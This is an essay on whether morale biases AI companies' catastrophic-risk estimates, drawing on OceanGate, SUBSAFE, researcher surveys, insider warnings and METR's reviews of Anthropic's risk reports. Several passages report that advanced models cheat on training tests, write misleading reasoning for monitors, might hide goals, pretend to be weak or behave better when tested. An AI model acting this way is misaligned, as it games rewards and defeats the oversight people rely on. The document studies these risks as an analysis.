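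Titan is therefore good evidence that a company's risk estimate can fall without anyone changing their mind, but poor evidence that morale lowers a whole team's estimates. Suppose two of ten engineers put the chance of disaster at 40% and the other eight put it at 5%. If the company fires the two, the average falls from 12% to 5%, and a new survey would show a calm and united team. According to Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*, Rush told Lochridge at their last meeting that "there has to be some confidence in senior management". When confidence is a condition of employment, a survey of the remaining staff can reveal little about the danger.

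OceanGate's safety manual required staff to cancel any dive that collected three "strikes", or serious safety problems, but the U.S. Coast Guard found no dive that OceanGate had ever cancelled for this reason. Former employees did not know how the scores were calculated.

### Commitment to the work and loyalty to the employer

Accidents can't show whether committed employees generally judge or report risks differently. Studies of ordinary workplaces provide better evidence, though none had employees estimate a danger.

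For *The Call of the Wild* (2009), Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson interviewed zookeepers, then surveyed keepers at 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. Zookeepers often accept low pay and hard physical work because they feel born to look after animals. Those with a stronger sense of calling found more meaning in their work and were more willing to give up pay, free time and comfort for it. They also saw caring for animals as a moral duty, expected managers to share it, and held their zoo to a higher standard.

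A sense of calling may therefore make employees easier to exploit but also harder to deceive. An AI researcher who sees preventing a catastrophe as her life's work could object to a careless risk report as a devoted zookeeper would object to a dirty enclosure. The survey measured attitudes at one moment, so it cannot show that the calling caused the high standards. People with high standards may be more likely to describe their work as a calling.

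Loyalty to an employer is a different attitude. In two field studies, Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell (2010) asked employees how far they felt their organization's successes and failures as their own, and whether they would do unethical things to help it, such as exaggerating the quality of its products or hiding damaging information from the public. Employees who identified more strongly with their organization were more willing to do these things, but only if they also believed strongly in returning favours.

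This research is about what people say they would do, and about knowingly misleading others. If it applies to AI companies, it suggests that some loyal employees might soften a published risk estimate while privately believing the risk is higher. They would be strategically misrepresenting the risk on the company's behalf, and might see this as gratitude.

In 2000 Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken proposed a theory of organizational silence, in which most members of an organization keep their worries about it to themselves. They argued that silence begins with managers who fear criticism, assume they know best and see disagreement as a sign of an unhealthy organization. Such managers keep decisions at the top and create few ways for staff to report problems. Employees compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is useless or dangerous. In 2003 Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin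 interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Many feared being seen as troublemakers and damaging relationships they valued.

Silence, like strategic misrepresentation, leaves private risk estimates higher than the official one, whereas morale lowers private and official estimates alike. NASA before Challenger looks more like silence, as would any AI lab where staff privately rate the danger higher than executives do, a gap some reports describe. An anonymous survey would not show whether silence or morale was responsible if the most worried people had already left, as the OceanGate example shows.

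### Committed organizations without a disaster

Investigators examine organizations after a disaster, which makes any common feature of those organizations look like a cause. Suppose 100 organizations run dangerous technology, 80 of them have a strong sense of mission, and each has a 10% chance of a disaster whatever its culture. About eight mission-driven organizations and two others will have disasters. Somebody who studies only the disasters will find a strong sense of mission in about eight cases out of ten, even though it made no difference.

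Hindsight adds a second distortion. After an accident, investigators know which warning mattered and can trace it through years of memos. Before the accident, it was one of many, and most of the others concerned problems that never caused an accident. Feynman and the Columbia board had good evidence that NASA's standards had slipped, but they did not compare NASA with a similar agency that had avoided disaster.

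The US Navy offers one such comparison. In April 1963 the submarine Thresher sank during a test dive with 129 people on board. The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a programme that covers every part of a submarine that keeps the sea out or helps the crew recover from flooding. The Columbia board later recommended it to NASA as one of three models for managing high risk.

SUBSAFE depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, which means recorded facts from measurements, tests or inspections that others can verify. If the record for a weld is missing, the Navy treats the weld as unproven, however good the welder was. The manager who has to deliver the submarine on time cannot waive a technical requirement, because separate authorities control the technical standards and check that the work meets them. Staff also take yearly training that covers the loss of the Thresher. Submariners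 and shipbuilders are at least as committed to their mission as NASA's staff were. SUBSAFE does not require them to be less committed, but it does not count their confidence as evidence.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or about one every three years. It has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since, though the Scorpion, which was not certified, sank in 1968 with 99 men. SUBSAFE does not explain all of the improvement, since submarine design and navigation also got better and some of the early losses had causes it does not address. But a change this large is hard to attribute to luck, and it shows that a strongly committed organization can still judge danger strictly.

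SUBSAFE also had an easier problem than AI companies have. It covers flooding but leaves out many other dangers, including fire and collision. The Navy knows what flooding is, how much pressure a hull must withstand, and how to test a pipe before anyone's life depends on it. AI companies can demand the same kind of evidence for some safeguards, such as whether a monitoring system stops a model it flags. But they have no equivalent of a pressure test for whether a model will pursue hidden goals once it is powerful enough to succeed, so that estimate still depends heavily on staff judgment.

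## What AI lab staff say about risk

AI companies rely on staff judgment for their hardest risk estimates. If morale lowers those estimates, people who build AI should see less danger than equally well-informed people who work elsewhere. Surveys of the AI industry as a whole weakly support this prediction. But at the few companies that build the most capable models, the staff who have spoken up seem more worried than outsiders.

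### Industry and academic researchers

In the best-known survey, conducted in 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. For one version of the question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so a minority with high estimates pulled the average up. These figures combine researchers in companies and universities.

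Severin Field compared the two groups in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed 1,090 people and 111 (10%) answered. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Industry | Academics | Safety researchers |
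|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 3.50 | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 2.93 | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |

Industry staff were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, as the morale argument predicts. But they were less likely to think that AGI is far away or that people can always switch off a dangerous AI. Fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry, and individual answers typically varied by more than a point, so these differences could all be due to chance. Safety researchers were clearly more worried than either group, but most came from a single AI safety fellowship, and people who apply for one probably already think the risk is serious.

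*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey that found a clearer difference. It collected 4,260 responses in June and July 2024, with a response rate of 7.6%. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They were also more likely to name job losses (9% against 7%) or hype (7% against 4%) as their main worry, so they were not simply less worried about everything.

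Only 3% of all respondents named existential risk as their biggest worry, but this doesn't measure how likely they thought extinction was. A researcher who puts the chance at 10% could still worry more about fraud, which she can already see happening. Opinion has probably also shifted since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced models.

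The "industry" group in these surveys includes many people who have never worked on such models. O'Donovan and colleagues cite earlier sociological research suggesting that the people closest to a technology are less sure about it than people one step removed. Engineers who build products on another company's model would then be more confident than the people who trained it. If so, industry as a whole could be complacent while staff at the leading companies are not.

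### Forecasters and AI specialists

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament that compared specialists in several global risks with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants made forecasts alone, then debated them with others of their own type, and then in mixed teams. They could win prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. At the end, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

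AI specialists in the tournament gave a higher estimate than superforecasters, but they typically worked at universities, research labs and think tanks, so their estimates are weak evidence of what staff at AI companies think. Biology specialists also gave higher estimates than superforecasters. They put the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100 at 10.25%, while superforecasters put it at 4%. People who think a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it, which could produce the same gap in any field.

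Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. Specialists had given AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%. AI did reach that standard by 2025. But across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people with accurate short-term forecasts did not hold any particular view of long-term risk. The specialists' better record on AI progress is therefore only weak evidence that they were right about extinction.

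Superforecasters have since changed their minds about the speed of progress. In a spring 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

That survey belongs to a regular series, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), that polls computer scientists, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters and the public. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical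 tasks.

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures show how hard it is to compare insiders' risk estimates with outsiders'. Suppose that only these two scenarios were possible and that everyone agreed with the median expert about the danger in each. A professor who gave rapid progress a 20% chance would put the total risk by 2100 at 3.6%, while a company researcher who gave it a 90% chance would put it at 9.2%. Her estimate would be about two and a half times as high only because she thinks rapid progress is more likely.

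The morale argument is about how dangerous staff think the systems they expect to build will be. To test it, a survey would have to ask lab staff and outsiders to estimate the risk assuming the same rate of progress. No published survey appears to have asked lab staff for such an estimate.

The choice of outsiders matters as well. The panel estimated the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. But the public is more pessimistic about the overall balance of risks and benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of AI researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of people in an earlier British survey.

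### Asking lab staff directly

No representative survey of lab employees' estimates of catastrophic risk seems to exist either. Anthropic's February survey of 16 staff asked about a model's abilities instead. The nearest substitute is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which compares lab staff with academics using 25 interviews from August and September 2025. The interviewees were seven current and four former researchers at leading AI companies, nine academics, and five people from other companies and nonprofits.

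Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those with little concern about it were mostly academics. Every current lab researcher said that colleagues regularly discussed the prospect of AI improving itself. One was impressed that company leaders raised such worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them.

Academics described pressure in the other direction. One said that raising these scenarios in a university risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor said that people who did not criticize an idea seemed not to know enough. These interviews suggest that outsiders, the neutral group in the morale argument, can also have social reasons to give a low estimate.

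A former lab researcher offered a simpler reason for the difference, which is that people inside the labs had watched AI improve for years as one argument after another for a slowdown proved wrong. If he is right, insiders are more worried because they have better evidence. The tournament results fit this explanation, since the group that knew more about AI was less surprised by its progress.

The interviews have limits. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 of them, about one in seven, took part. Ten of the 25 came through personal recommendations or contacts from an AI safety training programme, and such people are probably more worried than their colleagues. The interviewers also asked how important one risk was and did not collect probabilities.

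In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement warning of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow progress if necessary. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. This shows that concern extends beyond a few safety specialists. It doesn't show how high the signers' estimates are, because someone who thinks the chance is 2% and someone who thinks it is 60% could both call it a real risk. The number of signers also leaves out people who read the statement and declined to sign.

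### Warnings from inside the companies

The most explicit estimates came out in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Nolan notes that researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before. This time, current and former lab researchers followed with their own estimates. The figures below come from Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

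| Researcher | Position | Chance of human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment research at Anthropic | More than 10% within a decade |
| Neel Nanda | Research scientist at Google DeepMind | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50%, with no date given |
| Marcus Williams | OpenAI | Reportedly 70% within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

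These estimates are far above the outside experts' median. The expert panel put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050, even if progress is rapid. Hubinger gave more than 10% for a worse outcome within ten years. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, gave no figure but saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

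These people chose to speak, so their estimates are probably not typical of their companies. Hubinger also works to reduce this danger. Safety staff may see more danger because their job is to look for it, much as the auditors were stricter when they thought they worked for an investor.

In November, the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

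The sources gave two technical reasons for concern. Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating on the tests. Researchers used to check a model's intentions by reading the reasoning it wrote before it answered, but the most advanced models now write out less of their reasoning and sometimes produce a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

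This is the strongest evidence against the claim that morale lowers staff estimates. These employees work on the models and have strong reasons to want them released, yet they doubt that release would be safe. The main weakness is that "many" could describe a small minority. If one in 20 employees at a company of 2,000 held this view, that would be 100 people, more than enough to provide two dozen sources. Employees who are content with their company's safety work also have less reason to talk to a reporter.

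Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, which resembles the gap between NASA's engineers and managers before the Challenger disaster. But executives have sounded alarmed too. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, report that days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, had described AI as speeding into a frightening and uncontrollable phase. OpenAI told Axios its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

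The public warnings are evidence against the third step in the morale argument, that optimism lowers staff estimates, at least for the people who gave the warnings. But a company could still publish a low figure while many of its employees privately thought the risk was higher.

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear. If his account is accurate, they publicly understate their private estimates of risk, which points to strategic misrepresentation or caution about public opinion rather than morale.

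### A former employee on his own bias

The best testimony for the morale argument comes from Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and left in the summer of 2026 after leading an internal research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he says he left partly because he no longer felt confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. He then talked to hundreds of people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. Although he had doubts before leaving, he writes, "I didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left."

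In his account, Anthropic's staff see themselves as altruistic, so they find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work might do harm. The company justifies building powerful AI partly by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead. This justification weakens as staff think better of rivals such as OpenAI, so staff have a reason to keep thinking badly of those companies. He adds that shared biases are especially hard to notice among intelligent, well-meaning colleagues.

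This is close to what the models of collective denial predict, and Zarkesh can describe the belief from the inside. But he writes about Anthropic's effect on the world and its view of its rivals. He doesn't say that he or his colleagues underestimated the chance of a catastrophe, and he gives no figures from before or after he left.

The bias he describes could even raise an employee's total estimate. Suppose the true risk of catastrophe is 15% whichever company leads, and Anthropic has a 40% chance of leading. An employee who wants to believe in her company might put the risk at 12% if Anthropic leads and 25% if a rival does. Her total estimate would be about 20%, which is too high, even though she underestimates the danger from her own company. Her job can seem worthwhile even if the total risk is high, because she thinks the risk is 13 points lower if Anthropic leads.

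Staff can believe that AI is very dangerous and still engage in motivated reasoning about their own employer. To detect this, a survey would have to ask staff at different companies how dangerous each company's systems are, and compare their answers. Even then, rating one's own employer as the safest would not by itself show bias, because staff at the most careful company would be right to do so.

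Zarkesh's new view might be more accurate because he no longer needs the old one, or he might have exchanged the shared view of one group for the assumptions of another. After leaving, he spent three months with other people, many of whom probably had opinions about Anthropic too. He had also begun to doubt before he left, so leaving cannot have caused the whole change.

### Working on something they fear

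If many staff think AI is dangerous, anyone making the morale argument needs to explain why those staff keep building it. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who conducts long off-the-record interviews with researchers at the leading labs, discussed their motives with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026. Some were optimistic about what AI would do for humanity. Others thought it was coming whatever they did, or wanted to secure their own future before AI left most people without economic power.

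Only the first of these motives requires hope about the outcome. Someone who believes AI is inevitable can think it very dangerous and still keep working on it, because she thinks her leaving would change nothing. Sun also asked researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all said they had no idea, and many expected AI to eliminate a large number of jobs. They were willing to predict serious harm from their own work, although losing a job is very different from dying in a catastrophe.

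Sun also met a few influential people in AI who didn't care whether humans stay in control, or who preferred that AIs take over. She doesn't think this view is common in the labs. But it could distort a survey of risk estimates, because a person who holds it might expect the same future as a worried colleague and not count it as a catastrophe. That person's low estimate would come from their values, so neither better evidence nor lower morale would change it.

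Sun's interviews do not show how common each motive is. She chose the researchers herself, some of them were friends, and she has not published a count of their answers.

### Who joins, who leaves and who speaks

Hiring probably pushes labs' risk estimates both up and down. Lab researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" in AI often leave academia to join the labs. People who expect very powerful AI are also more likely to fear it. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of surveyed researchers who thought AGI inevitable worried most about existential risk or the control of AI, compared with 1% of those who did not. Zarkesh believes Anthropic selects for altruistic people, who may join because they are worried.

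Other pressures may keep worried people out. Sun told Qureshi that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, and that this discourages young people from choosing safety work over making AI more capable. She thinks technical safety research has suffered less, partly because respected pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about the risks. Nobody has measured whether hopeful or fearful people are more overrepresented among those who join, and the answer probably differs between companies.

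Resignations are easier to see, but their effect on risk estimates is also unclear. When a worried employee leaves, the average estimate among the remaining staff falls. But Coxon's departure prompted colleagues to state their own fears in public, which may have raised the estimates that outsiders hear and perhaps other staff's own estimates.

Pay gives employees a reason to stay and to avoid alarming investors. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that packages for the most sought-after researchers have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. An employee with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if a public warning cut the share price by 10%. Leading researchers are also scarce, which gives them unusual freedom to speak. Many criticize company policy on social media, and OpenAI staff say they helped move the company towards supporting regulation. No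 study has compared employees' risk estimates with the value of their shares.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 showed that this freedom has limits, though the two sides disagree about why the company fired them. According to Curi, the company said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust it needs to keep its systems safe. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reported both accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found policy violations and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he had done it.

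Outsiders don't have the evidence to tell which account is right, but the effect on other staff may be the same either way. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who is unsure which rule led to the dismissals may say less to everyone outside. Her private estimate of the risk would not change, but public statements and outside reviews would become a poorer guide to what staff believe. Still, OpenAI has a legitimate need to protect some information, since a leak about a dangerous model could do harm.

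### Whether insiders exaggerate the danger

Many people suspect the opposite bias, that AI companies exaggerate dangers such as a model escaping human control to make their products seem powerful. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that observers widely took Hubinger's warning for either a blunder or fear marketing, because it came weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Sceptics interviewed by Field and colleagues similarly said that labs dependent on investors have a reason to overstate what their systems can do.

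Coxon, who gave up his job to issue his own warning, denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. If they were, executives would sound more frightened in public than in private, but he said they sound more frightened in private. Axios reported that influential figures in AI had been giving similar estimates for years, so the share sale cannot explain where the estimates came from, though it could explain why a company was happy to let people repeat them.

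The warnings also hurt the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon, an important customer, rejected the warning. But Curi reports that companies now expect some regulation and are trying to shape it in their favour, which is easier for a company that the public sees as taking risk seriously. An OpenAI investor also said that AI chief executives must make safety a priority to keep their best researchers. A public warning may therefore help a company recruit while harming it in Washington, and its net commercial value is hard to judge.

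Sun advises reporters to check whether groups with different interests agree. When companies, academics, politicians of both parties and independent experts all worry about something, as with cyberattacks and biological weapons, she thinks it is probably not hype. Extinction does not pass this test yet, because academics and government officials are much less convinced of it than the lab researchers who have spoken out. Those researchers may be exaggerating, or they may be the first to see the danger. On the speed of AI progress, at least, METR's later measurements supported the insiders.

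## AI labs' risk reports compared with outside reviews

Since October 2025, METR staff have also checked the verdicts in several of Anthropic's official risk reports, often with access to evidence that Anthropic did not publish. These reviews are the best evidence on the last step in the morale argument, that low estimates survive into official documents. Because METR doesn't know the true risk either, it can show that an argument is weak or a sentence too confident, but not that the estimate is wrong.

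### Agreement on the verdict, doubts about the argument

Four of METR's reviews compare with Anthropic's verdicts as follows:

| METR's review | Anthropic's verdict | METR's verdict | Where METR had more doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Agrees that it is low | Whether the models could hide bad intentions |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Agrees | Whether Anthropic's tests would catch misbehaviour |
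| May 2026 | Risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Agrees, but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate | Whether a staff survey could rule this ability out |
| November 2026 | Risk from automated research is low, and the models have not crossed the early-warning threshold | Agrees that risk is low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed | How much AI was speeding up research |

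In all four cases, METR accepted Anthropic's overall risk verdict, but its main disagreement was that Anthropic was more reassuring than METR thought the evidence allowed.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues based their verdict in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) partly on the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR's reviewers replied in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that a model might act on a bad goal without ever writing it down, so reading its reasoning would not reveal the goal. They considered this unlikely for Opus 4. They also rejected an argument that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, noting that it might be waiting for a better opportunity.

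METR's main doubt in March was about Anthropic's alignment tests, which look for bad behaviour by a model. A model may behave better than usual if it realizes it is being tested. METR had also noticed some minor misbehaviour that the tests missed, and suspected there was more.

### The survey behind the February verdict

METR's most critical review came out in May 2026 and covered the automated research section of the February report. Opus 4.6 had reached the top scores on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so those tests could no longer measure its capability. According to METR, the report's verdict therefore rested mainly on the survey of 16 staff.

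On the main question, whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, the lowest available answer was "unlikely", which the questionnaire defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 respondents would have chosen that answer whether they put the chance at 1% or 45%.

Eleven of the 16 people said straight away that the model was unlikely to meet the threshold. Anthropic sent direct messages to the other five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a "no". The accurate result was 15 people who thought it unlikely and one whose view was unclear.

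Nobody asked the 11 whether they had also misread the question, although some might have been thinking of a harder threshold. METR worried that staff would feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It found no sign of strong pressure here, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

The survey's wording also suggested an answer. Its title referred to ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards under Anthropic's policy, and according to its opening line, staff's answers would help rule that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

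METR graded each problem as minor or significant. The last column below is an inference from METR's descriptions.

| Problem | METR's grade | Which way it pushes the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer was "below 50%" | Significant | Reassuring, because Anthropic treated it as a "no" |
| Anthropic gave no argument that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous research | Significant | Reassuring |
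| Anthropic ignored the chance that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant | Reassuring |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | Reassuring |
| Staff may judge AI's effect on their work badly | Significant | Either way |
| Anthropic followed up only the five worrying answers | Minor | Reassuring |
| The title and wording hinted at the expected answer | Minor | Reassuring |
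| The report left out the word "modest" when describing the improved tools | Minor | Reassuring |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Either way |

Seven of the nine problems made the model look safer, and none clearly made it look more dangerous. If each of the seven had been equally likely to point either way, the chance of all seven making the model look safer would be 1 in 128. That figure overstates the evidence, because several of the problems come from the same questionnaire. METR was also checking an argument that the risk was very low, so it had little reason to list mistakes that made the risk look higher. A reviewer of an alarming report would probably list the opposite kind of mistake.

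METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer and restore the word "modest", so it left those two criticisms out of an updated version of its review. It published both versions and recommended the original. It also advised Anthropic to survey more people, use neutral wording, and offer an answer option such as "very unlikely" (below a 1% chance).

### Evidence that arrived after the decision

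METR agreed with Anthropic's verdict but found the company's evidence for it inadequate. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Unpublished material from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, helped somewhat. But METR also needed evidence from outside the company, which came from its own tests of Opus 4.6 and from months of public use with no credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

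An uneventful release can be strong evidence about what a model can do. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Opus 4.6 could automate a whole field, and an 80% chance that somebody would have noticed within a few months if it could. If nobody noticed in that time, the chance that it could automate a field falls to about 2%. This is much stronger evidence than NASA's 24 safe shuttle flights, because even a dangerous shuttle usually lands safely, while a model this capable would probably be noticed.

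METR wrote in March that it would have been less confident in its verdict if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is weaker evidence when the risk is sabotage, because a model hiding its goals would also behave well for weeks. If there were only a 20% chance of noticing such a model, a 10% estimate that the model is hiding its goals would fall only to about 8%.

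In either case, the evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, and no such evidence will exist for models the company uses only internally. An accurate verdict is therefore weak evidence that the company's method works. If Opus 4.6 had been more dangerous, the same questionnaire might have produced the same reassuring answer.

### Whether AI had doubled the pace

In July, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research so that a doubling of progress due to AI would meet it, even if people still directed the research. This partly addressed METR's objection that danger could come before full automation.

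The public August report expressed more certainty than the private one, which put the speed-up just below two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A company that puts its best estimate just below a limit and admits it could be wrong has to accept a large chance, perhaps 30% or 40%, that it is already over the limit.

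METR could judge that the risk was low and that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold, because an early-warning threshold is meant to be reached before the danger is. METR disagreed with Anthropic about how close the danger was.

METR also measured the speed-up itself. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team's main measure was an index combining scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

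The result depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's older models were more capable than their scores indicated, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic trains its models less specifically for benchmarks than its rivals do. If the older models were underrated, Anthropic's public statement in August could have been correct.

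Most of METR's team still concluded that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, partly because of evidence Anthropic barred them from publishing. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. They said a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

| Source | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
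| Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, forecasting for 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times |
| Anthropic's public report, August | Less than 2 times |
| Anthropic's private report, August | Just below 2, possibly higher |
| Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 times |
| METR, November | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also possible |
| Anthropic staff, informal polls in October | About 12 times, for their own work only |

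Anthropic's public wording in August may have slightly understated the acceleration, but outsiders such as Greenblatt and METR's team had expected much less. They had no stake in Anthropic's mission, so morale cannot explain their error, which came mainly from a lack of evidence. The Greenblatt and Opus 5.5 figures come from Mowshowitz.

### Twelve times faster

The staff figure is only weak evidence against the morale argument. It counts against the argument because people who believe AI makes their work 12 times faster should give a higher estimate of the danger from automated research. But staff answered by adding emoji reactions to a message in the company's chat system, so they could see how their colleagues had voted. METR treated the results as very loose evidence. In its 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

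The staff figure may still be consistent with METR's. Cotra explains that doubling a company's overall progress requires much more than doubling the speed of its researchers. Her reasoning is easiest to follow with round numbers:

1. Take the earlier example, in which a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale and a doubled year an 81-fold gain. Suppose that larger training runs and better methods each supply a threefold gain in the normal year.
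2. If training runs still grow threefold in the doubled year, better methods have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three normal years' worth.
3. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of the amount of labour multiplied by the amount of computing power.
4. To triple progress with the same computing power, the company needs nine times as much labour.

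Cotra's own range is four to nine times. She raises it to about ten because easy discoveries run out faster when research speeds up, and notes that this is surprisingly close to the figure of 12.

The match depends on assuming that labour and computing power matter equally. If labour accounted for one-third of progress in finding methods, tripling that progress would take 27 times as much labour. If labour accounted for two-thirds, it would take only about five times as much. So Cotra's calculation shows that staff could be right about their own work, but does not show that they are. Anthropic's official estimate in August was below two, so it did not take its staff's impressions at face value.

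### When companies raised their estimates or stopped work

Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In Bénabou's theory, an estimate that never changes would be a sign of denial, so this revision is some evidence against it.

It also raised its estimate for known chemical and biological weapons after finding a previously unnoticed 11-month gap in the classifiers, the automated filters meant to block dangerous requests. The earlier estimate had assumed better protection than was in place. This looks like ordinary error. Morale could have contributed if confidence in the filters made staff slower to check them, but there is no direct evidence of that.

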